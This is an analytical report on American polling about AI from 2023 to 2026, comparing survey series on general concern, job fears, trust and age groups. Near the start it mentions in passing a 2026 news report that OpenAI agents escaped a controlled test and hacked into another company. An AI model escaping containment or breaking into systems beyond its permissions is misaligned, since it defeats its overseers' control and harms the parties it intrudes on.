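# Why American anxiety about AI rose around 2025: fears about capabilities, jobs and China

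## What rose, and how public anxiety is measured

Americans have been uneasy about artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 1987. That year, 39% told the polling firm Cambridge Reports that AI would do society more harm than good, while 20% expected more good than harm, according to Monmouth University (2023), which has since asked the question twice. The unease has lately become a national political issue. A common explanation is that Americans grew much more anxious around 2025 because the most advanced AI systems had abruptly become much more capable. By this account, Americans had worried about losing their jobs and falling behind China, and now they worried about what those systems could do.

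Parts of this account appeared throughout the news in autumn 2026. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took a Politico poll to mean that most people believe AI could destroy humanity. Reuters (2026), in *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, reported a poll alongside the news that OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. An Associated Press story, published by Fortune as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), described loss of human control over AI as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern. But in the poll behind that story, about as many adults thought it highly important for the government to protect workers as to keep AI under human control, about eight in ten in each case. A truck driver in rural Minnesota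 brought up *The Terminator* after telling the reporters that his first concern was losing his job.

The account makes three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that anxiety rose around 2025. Anxiety here means general concern, a person's overall worry about AI, which pollsters measure without naming a particular harm. To support the claim, answers to an identically worded question should be steady through 2023 and 2024 and then rise by more than chance would explain, preferably in polls from more than one organisation. If the rise came in 2023 and concern has been level since, or if it came only in 2026, then concern did rise but the claimed date is wrong.

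Another possibility is that the object of the worry changed. This is harder to show, because capability fears (worries that advanced AI will escape human control, enable mass harm or end human life) must have grown while worry about jobs and China shrank or at least fell behind. Testing this requires a poll that covers several harms or lets people answer in their own words, since a poll that asks only about extinction can't show whether other worries grew too. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked people to answer in their own words in June 2025. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of the 57% of adults who rated AI's risks to society as high, 27% gave as their reason the erosion of human skills and connections, 18% the damage to accurate information and 17% people's ability to control AI.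 The most common reason was therefore neither a capability fear nor a worry about jobs or China. The answers about control were not all about AI escaping it either, as one man said society would be too slow to regulate.

The last claim is that capability jumps explain the timing. A capability jump is a marked rise, over weeks or months, in what the best AI systems can do. The order of events matters but can't settle the claim alone, because any two things that rise in the same years will seem related. Better evidence would be a change in worry between polls taken just before and just after a jump, a larger change among people who had heard of the jump, and a change that lasted for months. An experiment in which people became more worried after learning what new systems can do would also help. Polls that stayed flat through the biggest jumps would count against the claim, as would a rise that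 fit layoffs or executives' warnings better. One older result already seems to conflict with it. In January 2023, Monmouth found about the same level of worry about extinction among people who had followed AI news closely and people who had heard little or nothing. But that poll compared different people at one moment, and the claim is about change over time.

### The older worries

Fear for jobs is much older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. How widespread it appears depends on whether pollsters ask people about their own jobs or about jobs in general. Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, a short history of such questions, starts with a 1965 Harris survey in which 8% of Americans felt threatened by automation at work, and ends with a 2025 survey in which 56% expected AI to reduce job opportunities. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first question was about a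 threat at work and the second was about jobs across the country. Smith and Anderson (2017), in *Automation in Everyday Life*, asked both kinds of question in a single Pew survey and got very different answers. Of all adults, 72% were worried about a future in which robots and computers do many human jobs. Of workers, 30% thought it at least somewhat likely that machines would mostly do their own job within their lifetimes, including 7% who thought it very likely.

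Most Americans were already pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs before the current wave of AI. In 2015, Monmouth University found that 72% of Americans expected thinking machines to hurt jobs and the economy, and in January 2023 it found that 73% did. A poll showing that seven in ten Americans expect AI to hurt jobs would therefore not be evidence of a change in opinion.

The idea of a race with China is more recent. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which is critical of the idea, dates American fears of losing to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned the Senate that some regulation would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. A national security commission gave a similar warning in 2021, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips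 in October 2022, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 aimed for global dominance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019 for talk of AI as a competition. It found that the number of such articles kept growing, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015. This is compatible with Transformer's date of 2017, since CSET also counted rivalry between companies and between other countries.

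Both histories are about politicians, executives and journalists. Neither shows that ordinary Americans worried much about China's AI. Anyone who argues that public worry shifted away from China first needs evidence that the public was worried about China.

Fears about AI's capabilities also predate 2025. Prominent researchers and executives warned publicly of extinction in 2023, and a good part of the public was worried by then. In April of that year, YouGov found that 46% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, although at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people. In Monmouth's polling, the share of people at least somewhat worried about AI as a threat to human existence rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in January 2023.

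### Repeated questions and kinds of sample

Monmouth uses a trend question, which a pollster repeats in the same words so that the answers can be compared over time. Between 2015 and 2023, worry about AI's threat to human existence rose by 11 points, while the share expecting more harm than good went from 42% to 41% and the share expecting harm to jobs barely changed. A general souring on AI should have moved all three. It looks more like one specific fear grew while broader pessimism held steady, and this happened before the period the common account covers.

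Such series are scarce. Our World in Data notes that most surveys of opinion on AI capture a single moment, and GovAI's *Trend across time* shows why separate surveys are hard to compare. The US National Science Foundation asked eight times between 1983 and 2003 whether "computers and factory automation" would create more jobs than they eliminated. GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, asked again in 2018, but about "automation and AI", and online instead of by telephone. Agreement was 12 points lower than in 2003, and "don't know" was 18 points higher. GovAI lists three possible explanations without choosing between them. People may have changed their minds, the new wording may have made them less sure, or the switch to an online survey may have mattered, since some studies find that people choose "don't know" more often online.

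It also matters how the pollster finds people. For a probability sample, the pollster draws names or addresses at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. Kennedy and colleagues surveyed 5,023 members of a standing Pew panel, most of whom Pew had recruited by post from randomly chosen home addresses. This is the better method, but it is far from perfect. The response rate was 3%, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it, and Pew has to weight the answers (count some people for more than others) so that the sample matches the population on traits such as education and party.

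YouGov selects and weights its samples from an opt-in panel, which is a pool of volunteers. Its April 2023 question on extinction went to 20,810 adults, four times as many as Pew's survey, but a large sample doesn't correct for differences between people who volunteer and people who don't. Errors in opt-in surveys may be twice as large, on average, as errors in surveys with probability samples, according to Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024). An opt-in trend can still be informative if the panel's slant stays about the same from year to year, but comparing an opt-in figure from 2023 with a probability-sample figure from 2025 is much riskier.

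### How large a change has to be

A poll's margin of error is how far a result may be from the true value because of chance in sampling, usually stated at 95% confidence. According to Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*, if a pollster ran the same survey 100 times with a margin of 3 points, about 95 of the results would fall within 3 points of the true value.

The margin on a change between two polls is larger than the margin on either, because chance acts on both. It is smaller than the sum of the two, because chance sometimes pushes both polls the same way, and then the errors partly cancel. For separate samples, one squares the margins, adds them and takes the square root. With 4 points on each poll:

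√(4² + 4²) = √32 ≈ 5.7 points

A 6-point rise is borderline, because if opinion had not moved, sampling chance alone would produce a change that large, up or down, about 4 times in 100. A 13-point rise is much clearer, since chance would produce one that large less than once in 100,000 tries. Pew's measure of concern rose 13 points between 2021 and 2025, and its margins of error are even smaller.

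Monmouth's 11-point rise is also larger than the margin of error on the change. The margins were 3.1 points in 2015 and 5.7 in 2023, which gives a margin of about 6.5 points on the change. The 2015 figure leaves out the extra uncertainty that weighting adds. If weighting inflated it as much as it did in 2023, the margin on the change would be about 7.7 points, still smaller than the rise.

Reuters reported a "new high" in September 2026, when 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The September margin of error was 3 points, and if August's was the same, the margin on the change is about 4.2 points, which is larger than the rise. The rise may still be real, and Pew points out that a run of small increases can amount to a trend even if each is within the margin. But Reuters and its polling partner Ipsos had been asking the question only since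 March 2026, so the result was the highest in about six months and can't show whether anxiety rose in 2025.

All of this covers only sampling error. Pollsters also miss some kinds of people, and others refuse to answer or misunderstand the question. Pew's 2024 guide puts the average total error closer to twice what the stated margin implies. Doubling the 5.7 gives 11.3, which is more than the 6-point rise but less than the 13-point one. That is probably too strict for a trend question, since a pollster who makes the same mistake every year will still get the change about right.

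### Concern, worry, expected harm and importance

Headlines use "anxiety" to describe answers to several different poll questions. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Because the question compares two feelings, someone whose concern has not changed in years will move into the "more concerned" group if their excitement wears off, while someone who is very frightened but just as excited will be counted as "equally both".

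In its extinction question, Monmouth asked people how worried they were about a single named harm, on a scale from "not at all" to "very". People can worry about a catastrophe they think is unlikely, so the figure doesn't measure the share of people who expect one.

When pollsters ask whether AI will do more harm than good, they are asking for a forecast, and the result depends heavily on whether there is a middle answer. Monmouth asked about society in 2023 and offered "about equal amounts of harm and good" as an answer. 46% chose it, while 41% expected more harm and 9% more good. Quinnipiac University (2025) asked about people's day-to-day lives and reported no middle group. In that poll, 44% expected more harm, 38% expected more good, and 18% gave no opinion. The missing middle answer and the switch from society to daily life would explain nearly all of the apparent rise in optimism from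 9% to 38%.

Measures can also differ on whether attitudes are improving or worsening. Gallup's (2026) yearly survey with Bentley University found that attitudes to AI cooled in 2026 after two years of improvement. Those two years include 2025, when attitudes are commonly said to have worsened.

Polls also measure salience, or how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. The standard measure is Gallup's (2026) regular open-ended question to Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents aren't given a list, so AI counts only if they think of it ahead of everything else. That is a much harder test than the Associated Press question on human control, where people could rate every goal as highly important.

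People can fear AI more than they fear running short of money and still vote on the economy. In October 2026, Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported on a Chapman University survey in which Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or not having enough money for the future. In the same month, Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, found that the economy was the top voting issue, and Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found it leading together with healthcare and the war with Iran. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) described another poll from that campaign, in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

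## Repeated polls on overall concern

At least six organisations have measured Americans' general concern about AI more than once since 2021, and they put the rise in different years. Pew Research Center has the longest series, and its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the wording and dates of all six surveys. Since 2023, Gallup and Bentley University have asked whether AI does more harm than good. In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Quinnipiac University asked a similar question about daily life, which it repeated in two polls with the same title in March and September 2026. Quinnipiac's interviewers call randomly generated phone numbers, while YouGov asks members of its opt-in panel whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative.

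The other two series are shorter. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises funders, asks how much people worry about AI. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed largely the same people twice in 2026 and published both sets of answers in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Series | Sample | Answer counted | Middle answer offered? | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
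| Pew Research Center | Probability panel; 3,488 people in 2026 | "More concerned than excited" about AI in daily life | Yes | Nov 2021: 37%; Dec 2022: 38%; Jul–Aug 2023: 52%; Aug 2024: 51%; Jun 2025: 50%; Jun 2026: 52% |
| Gallup | Probability panel; 3,270 in 2026 | AI does more harm than good | Yes | 2023: 40%; 2025: 31%; May 2026: 39% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Random phone sample; 1,562 in Apr 2025, 1,397 in Mar 2026 | AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | No | Apr 2025: 44%; Mar 2026: 55%; Sep 2026: 53% |
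| YouGov | Opt-in panel; about 1,100 in each of the last three polls | Effects on society will be somewhat or very negative | Yes | Dec 2024: 34%; Mar 2025: 40%; Apr 2025: 41%; Jun 2025: 47%; Aug 2025: 45%; Mar–Apr 2026: 46% |
| Rethink Priorities | Adjusted to match the adult population; about 5,600 in 2025 | Worry about AI "a fair amount" | Scale of worry | Jul–Sep 2024: 27%; Feb–Apr 2025: 29% |
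| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Probability panel; 1,330, then 1,320 | Impact on the US over ten years will be negative | Yes | Feb–Mar 2026: 41.9%; Jun–Jul 2026: 39.5% |

### The rises in 2023 and 2025

Nearly all of the rise in Pew's series came between mid-December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the first week of August 2023. The share of adults who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 52%. Most of the shift came from the "equally concerned and excited" group, which fell by 10 points, while the "more excited" group fell by 5. The three readings since then have been between 50% and 52%. The margin of error in 2026 was 1.8 points. If it was the same in 2025, the margin on the change between the two years is about 2.5 points, so the latest 2-point rise may be sampling error.

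Changes in Pew's method can't explain the jump. In 2021 Pew gave people a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", but it had switched to the current wording by December 2022, before concern rose. It added some telephone interviews only after June 2024, when concern had already been high for a year.

In Gallup's polls, by contrast, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. An 8-point rise in one year is large for a survey of this size, but it only returned the share to about its 2023 level. Gallup's polls therefore show a rise since 2025 but none since 2023.

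The best support for a rise in 2025 comes from YouGov and Quinnipiac. In YouGov's polls, negative expectations rose by 13 points between December 2024 and June 2025, more than twice the margin of error on the change. They then stopped rising, at 45% in August 2025 and 46% in spring 2026. If this series is right, the whole rise took about six months and was over by midsummer. But that conclusion depends heavily on the December 2024 reading. Measured from March 2025, the rise to spring 2026 is 6 points, which is borderline statistically significant for polls of this size.

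Quinnipiac University polls found that the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The published margin of error accounts for weighting in 2026 but not in 2025. The margin on the change is about 4.5 points when calculated the same way for both polls, well below the 11-point rise. Part of the rise came from people forming an opinion, as the share without one fell from 18% to 11% while the share expecting more good fell only 4 points. Among people with an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose 8 points, from 54% to 62%. In September 2026, the share of all respondents expecting more harm was 53%, little changed from March.

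Quinnipiac first asked this question in April 2025, so its polls can't show whether Americans were just as pessimistic in 2023. The rise in pessimism it found could be a rebound, like the one in Gallup's polls.

Rethink Priorities compared worry about AI in early 2025 with three earlier surveys using the probability of superiority, the chance that a randomly chosen person from the later survey is more worried than one from the earlier survey. Ties are split evenly, so 50% means no change. The probability was 59% against April 2023 and 57% against June 2023, both modest increases, and 51% against July to September 2024. In early 2025, a majority still worried "only a little bit" (37%) or "not at all" (19%). The organisation suggested that worry might be levelling off as people got used to AI, though it expected that a major AI event could raise it again. Its interviews ended in April 2025,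 so the survey would have missed any change later that spring. But if worry and expectations of harm move together, it should have picked up YouGov's reported rise in those expectations from 34% to 41% between December and April.

General concern seems to have been fairly steady during 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 2.4 points between late winter and summer, well within the margin of error. Among the 1,241 people it interviewed both times, answers also hardly moved on average. Over the same four months, opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61% in the whole sample, so the steadiness wasn't because the survey was too small to detect change or because people repeated their earlier answers.

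### Why the series disagree

The polls disagree partly because their questions measure different things. Pew asks how people's concern about AI compares with their excitement, while Gallup, Quinnipiac and YouGov ask for a judgement about harm or a forecast. If enough people had felt more concerned than excited since 2023 but decided only in 2025 that AI would do more harm than good, Pew's results would have stayed flat while Quinnipiac's rose. Between 2023 and 2025, people could also have stayed uneasy about AI while concluding that it was doing less damage than they had feared. This would reconcile Pew with Gallup, but nobody has shown that it happened, because no pollster asked the same people both questions throughout the period.

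Answer options have a large effect on levels. In March 2026, a YouGov poll for *The Economist* offered "equally positive and negative" as the middle answer, with "mostly" and "entirely" as the choices on either side. It found that 47% expected AI to have negative effects on society and 16% expected positive ones. About three weeks later, YouGov used its regular options, with "somewhat", "very" and "neither positive nor negative". The negative share barely changed, at 46%, but the positive share nearly doubled to 31%. Apparently many ambivalent people will say "somewhat positive" if the alternative is to say that AI will have no particular effect either way.

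Polls that leave out the middle answer get larger shares on both sides, as Quinnipiac's did in 2025. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) quotes an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, whereas only 9% chose the positive answer in Gallup's 2026 survey. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent probability surveys and finds that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. This is good evidence about the balance of opinion in 2026, but much weaker evidence about when opinion changed, because four of the five comparisons cover only one year.

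The answer options may also affect trends. Quinnipiac offers no middle answer, so ambivalent people have to pick a side, and a slight loss of confidence can move them from "more good" to "more harm". In Pew's and Gallup's surveys, the same people could stay in the middle. This may be why Quinnipiac found the largest rise after April 2025, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Gallup still found a rise of 8 points.

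Sample type alone doesn't explain why the polls differ. YouGov's panel is opt-in, so its rise would be weak evidence by itself, but Gallup and Quinnipiac, which use probability samples, also found more pessimism in 2026 than in 2025. Pew uses a probability sample too and found almost no change. Field dates don't explain the difference between Pew and YouGov either, because Pew conducted its 2025 interviews from 9 to 15 June, when most of YouGov's rise should already have been visible.

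Pew's question may also have a ceiling. Just over half of adults already say they are more concerned than excited, and they can become far more worried without changing their answer. Few people are still mainly excited, so few can switch from that group. The concerned share could still grow, however, because the 37% who feel both equally could become more concerned than excited.

Some signs suggest that concern has deepened, but none is conclusive. Between August 2025 and the spring of 2026, the share of YouGov's respondents who expected "very negative" effects from AI rose from 20% to 24%, a change within the margin of error, while the total expecting negative effects rose by one point. Anger has grown more clearly. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, the share of adults who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late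 2024 to 30% in the summer of 2026. However, Rutgers used a non-probability online sample, and anger isn't the same as anxiety.

### Young adults and other groups that moved

Pew's flat average hides large movements in opposite directions. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, broke the series down by age:

| Age | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
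| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Concern rose in every age group between 2022 and 2023. Between 2024 and 2026, it rose another 16 points among adults under 30, fell 9 points among those aged 50 to 64, and changed little in the two other groups. Adults under 30 were the least concerned group by a wide margin in 2024, but by 2026 adults aged 50 to 64 were the least concerned. Adults under 30 make up about a fifth of the adult population, so their 16-point rise added only about 3 points to the national figure, and the fall among 50-to-64-year-olds cancelled most of that.

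Figures for age groups have larger margins of error than those for the full sample. But even if people under 30 were only a tenth of Pew's respondents, the margin on a change in their views would be about 8 points, half the rise Pew found.

Gallup's figures for the same age group follow nearly the same path. The share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The common account therefore has the date about right for young adults. Their concern was steady or falling slightly through 2023 and 2024, then rose by much more than chance would explain. Two organisations found this using probability samples, each asking identical questions from year to year. This is the clearest rise around 2025 in any of these series, and it continued into 2026, when Gallup recorded a larger increase than the year before.

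Other surveys also show that young adults are now unusually pessimistic about AI's effect on society. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that in February 2026, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, against 37% of those aged 50 and over. People under 30 were also the most negative age group in both of Annenberg's waves, although their negative share fell from 53% to 47%. Each wave included only about 220 of them, so that fall could easily be chance.

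Quinnipiac's results fit less well. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose by 13 points in Generation Z (adults born from 1997 on), 12 among Millennials, 15 in Generation X (born from 1965 to 1980) and 7 among Baby Boomers. Generation X overlaps heavily with the group whose concern was falling in Pew's surveys. Sampling error in groups this small could explain part of the difference between the two pollsters' results, but probably not all of it. The difference between their questions may explain the rest.

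The breakdown by income is more striking than the one by age:

| Household income | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 59% | 60% |
| $50,000–$100,000 | 46% | 55% |
| $100,000–$200,000 | 37% | 55% |
| Over $200,000 | 30% | 41% |

Nearly all of the change came from households with incomes above $50,000. Poorer households were already pessimistic and stayed that way. In April 2025, households with incomes above $100,000 had been more likely to expect good than harm. The share expecting more harm than good rose from 36% to 50% among white-collar workers and from 54% to 59% among blue-collar workers. Pessimism rose by similar amounts among men and women, and women were about 12 points more pessimistic than men in the second poll.

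Much of the change since 2024 therefore came from people who had been relatively relaxed about AI. Young adults also fit this pattern. In 2021 a quarter of them were more excited than concerned, the highest share of any age group, but by 2026 only 11% were. Something new in 2025 may have affected optimists in particular, or other Americans may have become pessimistic earlier and these groups were catching up. The rise among white-collar workers also suggests worry about jobs, which separate questions measure more directly. Views differed less by party. In Pew's 2026 survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited.

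### People who use AI and people who know about it

People who use AI a lot expect less harm from it. In Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, 17% of those who used AI tools very often thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 33% of those who used them sometimes and 57% of those who never did. YouGov found in June 2025 that 27% of weekly users expected negative effects on society. Weekly users were about a third of the sample and the overall figure was 47%, so about 56% of everyone else must have expected them.

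Concern about AI has not fallen as people have become more familiar with it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew changed the question slightly in between. Over the same period, concern held steady in Pew's yearly series, and Gallup's measure of expected harm rose between 2025 and 2026. Gottfried and colleagues also found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults, and the age group in which concern has grown fastest is under 50.

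The more likely explanation is that optimists took up AI first and people who dislike it stay away. Annenberg's results slightly support this. Between its two waves in 2026, the share of adults who hadn't used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share of these non-users expecting a negative impact rose from 46% to 54%. Over the same period, both light and heavy users became less negative. Since 93% of the people in the first wave took part in the second, some sceptics may have stopped using AI and so moved from one group to the other. This is a guess, because Annenberg doesn't trace individual users in this way.

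The link between AI use and attitudes toward AI also depends on which attitude the pollster asks about. Rutgers University found that 48% of people who used AI every day were worried about it, almost the same as the 50% among all adults. Heavy users evidently expect more benefits than other people, but they don't seem to worry much less. Both can be true because people weigh good effects against bad ones when asked whether AI will do net harm, while a question about worry covers only the bad ones.

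If jumps in AI capability drove the rise in concern, people who follow AI closely should have changed their minds the most, and in Quinnipiac's polls they did. Among adults who said they knew "a great deal" about AI, the share expecting it to do more harm than good in daily life rose from 31% in April 2025 to 54% in March 2026. Among those who said they knew "hardly anything", it rose from 51% to 61%. By March 2026, 50% of the first group were "very concerned" about AI, compared with 31% of the second.

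Fewer than 200 people in each poll claimed to know a great deal, so the margin of error on the change is about 13 points, and the 23-point rise is well outside it. The larger problem is that people rated their own knowledge. Rutgers asked adults to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and daily users got 49% right on average, compared with 48% for everyone, even though 82% of daily users said they understood the basics. People who claim to know a great deal may just have heard a great deal, including warnings about jobs or about the companies. Their change of mind is consistent with a reaction to new capabilities, but also with a reaction to news coverage.

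### Trust in AI companies

Most Americans don't trust the businesses behind AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that about six in ten adults weren't confident in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, while 24% had some or a lot.

Distrust has grown in at least one respect. The share of adults who told Quinnipiac that the people and organisations leading AI development didn't represent their interests rose from 37% in April 2025 to 47% in March 2026, while the share who felt represented stayed at 5%. The increase came from people who had previously said they didn't know enough to answer, just as the rise in expected harm in Quinnipiac's polls came partly from people who had had no opinion. Over that year, many Americans who had no view of AI seem to have formed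 a negative one.

Gallup asks whether people trust businesses in general to use AI responsibly. The share with at least some trust fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. Answers to Gallup's question on harm followed the same course, improving up to 2025 and worsening afterwards. Trust fell most among adults under 30, from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Expectations of harm also rose most in this age group.

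This makes a connection between distrust and concern plausible, but it doesn't show that distrust causes concern, because the comparison is between groups and years. Someone who comes to think that AI is harmful will probably trust the companies less as well, and a third factor, such as worry about work, could contribute to both. The trust figures do suggest that a question about AI in general partly measures opinions of the people in charge of it. If so, general concern could rise after a scandal or a round of layoffs, even in a year when the technology barely advanced.

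Rutgers' tracking survey is a reason for caution here, because it found that confidence in AI to act in the public interest was 46% in the summer of 2026, almost unchanged since late 2024, though Democrats and Republicans had switched which was more confident. Confidence in a technology also differs from trust in its makers, and some people who distrust AI companies may still rely on their products.

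### The United States and other countries

In spring 2025, Pew asked its question about concern and excitement over AI in 25 countries for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). In that report's chapter *Concern and excitement about AI*, Corichi (2025) gives medians of 34% more concerned than excited, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% more excited. About half of Americans were mainly concerned, which put the United States among the most concerned countries, along with Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. South Korea had the lowest share, at 16%, according to a summary of the survey republished by The Living Library.

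In December 2022, before concern jumped in 2023, 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. That was already above the median Pew found across the 25 countries more than two years later. So whatever makes Americans more wary than most other people predates today's most capable systems.

AI's capabilities alone can't explain why concern was about three times as common in the United States as in South Korea. The leading chatbots became available in much of the world at about the same time, and South Koreans could see what they were capable of as easily as Americans could. The gap may come from differences in news coverage, confidence in government, job security or attitudes to technology in general, but one survey isn't enough to tell which of these matter. Some of it may also come from translation, or from how readily people in each country choose a middle answer.

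The comparison doesn't rule out capability jumps as an explanation for the timing. A jump could raise concern by 10 points in every country without changing the gaps between them. Testing this would require asking the same question in many countries over several years. A simultaneous rise in most of them would suggest a worldwide cause, while a rise only in the United States would suggest American layoffs, politics or news. Pew's 2025 survey covers a single season, so it can't show which happened. Purely American explanations also face a difficulty, because four countries with very different politics and economies were about as concerned as the United States.

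Across the 25 countries, Pew Research Center found that older people, women, people with less education and people who used the internet less were especially likely to be more concerned than excited. Americans fitted the age pattern in 2025, when 47% of those under 30 and 56% of those over 65 were mainly concerned. A year later the gap had shrunk to 4 points, and Americans under 30 were more likely to be mainly concerned than those aged 30 to 64. If young people in other countries, who use much the same products, haven't changed in the same way, young Americans' circumstances are a more likely cause of the shift than the products.

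## Job loss in polls and in labour-market figures

More Americans now expect AI to lead to job losses, which suggests that other fears have not replaced worry about jobs. Pew, Quinnipiac and Gallup have each repeated a question on the subject since 2024, using probability samples, and all three recorded their highest figure in 2026. The main contrary evidence is a YouGov result from mid-2025, which matters because it comes from the same polls that best support a rise in general concern that year.

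### Jobs across the country

Pollsters usually ask whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or no real change. YouGov (2026) has asked its opt-in panel a version of this question in polls for *The Economist*.

| Series | Period asked about | Share expecting fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park (Pew) | Next 20 years | 2024: 64%; Jun 2026: 71% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | None given | Apr 2025: 56%; Mar 2026: 70% |
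| Gallup, with Bentley University | Next 10 years | Before 2025: 75%; 2025: 73%; May 2026: 79% |
| YouGov | None given | Feb 2026: 63%, with no significant change since Sep 2025 |

The share of Quinnipiac respondents expecting fewer jobs rose by 14 points, about three times the margin of error on the change. The shares expecting more jobs and little difference each fell by 6 points, while the share with no answer fell by only 2. So most of the rise came from people changing their minds, unlike much of the rise in expected harm in the same two polls.

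Pew's 7-point rise is also much larger than chance would explain, but its surveys were two years apart and can't show when opinion changed. In Gallup's figures, which are more helpful on timing, expectations of job losses fell slightly up to 2025 and rose only afterwards, ending 4 points above where they started.

The share of YouGov respondents expecting fewer jobs was about the same in September 2025 and February 2026, and a YouGov poll around the start of April put it at 64%. If YouGov's result is right and Quinnipiac measured the same change in opinion, most of that change happened between April and September 2025. These dates are only a rough guide, because the two pollsters used different samples and slightly different questions.

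Levels like these aren't new, as Monmouth's 2015 poll showed, and McClain and Park note that job loss was already among the top reasons for concern about AI in 2021. Opinion has changed most among young adults, who used to be more hopeful than people in mid-career. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years, while it rose by only 3 points among those aged 50 to 64. Gallup found a rise from 62% to 75% among adults under 30 in a single year, while the share expecting AI to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%. But Gallup also found a 9-point rise, to 84%, among people aged 45 to 59.

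A poll by CBS News (2026) and YouGov in May 2026, by contrast, found that adults under 30 were less likely than adults overall to expect fewer jobs (57% against 65%). CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) suggests that young people may be less worried because they know the technology better. Quinnipiac's researchers drew the opposite conclusion from their March poll, in which Generation Z was both the most familiar with AI tools and the most pessimistic, at 81%. The probability samples are probably more reliable here. Pew has found that opt-in surveys are especially unreliable for young adults, partly because people who click through for the payment often give a false age.

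### One's own job

Far fewer workers expect to be replaced themselves. Quinnipiac University (2026) has asked employed adults three times how concerned they are that AI may make their jobs obsolete. Gallup asks workers about technology in general, and *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports the latest result.

| Series | What workers worried about | Share worried |
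|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | AI making their job obsolete | May 2023: 24%; Apr 2025: 21%; Mar 2026: 30% |
| Saad and earlier Gallup reports | Technology making their job obsolete | 2021: 15%; 2023: 22%; 2025: 20%; 2026: 27% |
| YouGov | AI costing them their job, or cutting their hours or pay | Jul 2023: 35%; Mar 2024: 35%; Aug 2024: 34%; Jun 2025: 35%; Mar–Apr 2026: 36% |

People can expect fewer jobs in the country and still feel safe in their own. If AI eliminated 5% of jobs, people who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would the 95% of workers who expected to keep theirs. People may also be too optimistic about themselves, as Quinnipiac's researchers suspect. In March 2026, 48% of workers weren't concerned at all about their own jobs.

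Quinnipiac's 9-point rise since April 2025 is larger than the margin of error on the change, which is about 6 points for the workers in its samples. The rise since May 2023 is 6 points, which could barely be explained by chance. Gallup's 7-point rise is also close to the smallest change a poll of that size can detect, but the two pollsters used different questions and found nearly the same pattern, in which worry about one's own job was no higher in 2025 than in 2023 and then rose. dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* (2026) describes Gallup's 27% as a new high.

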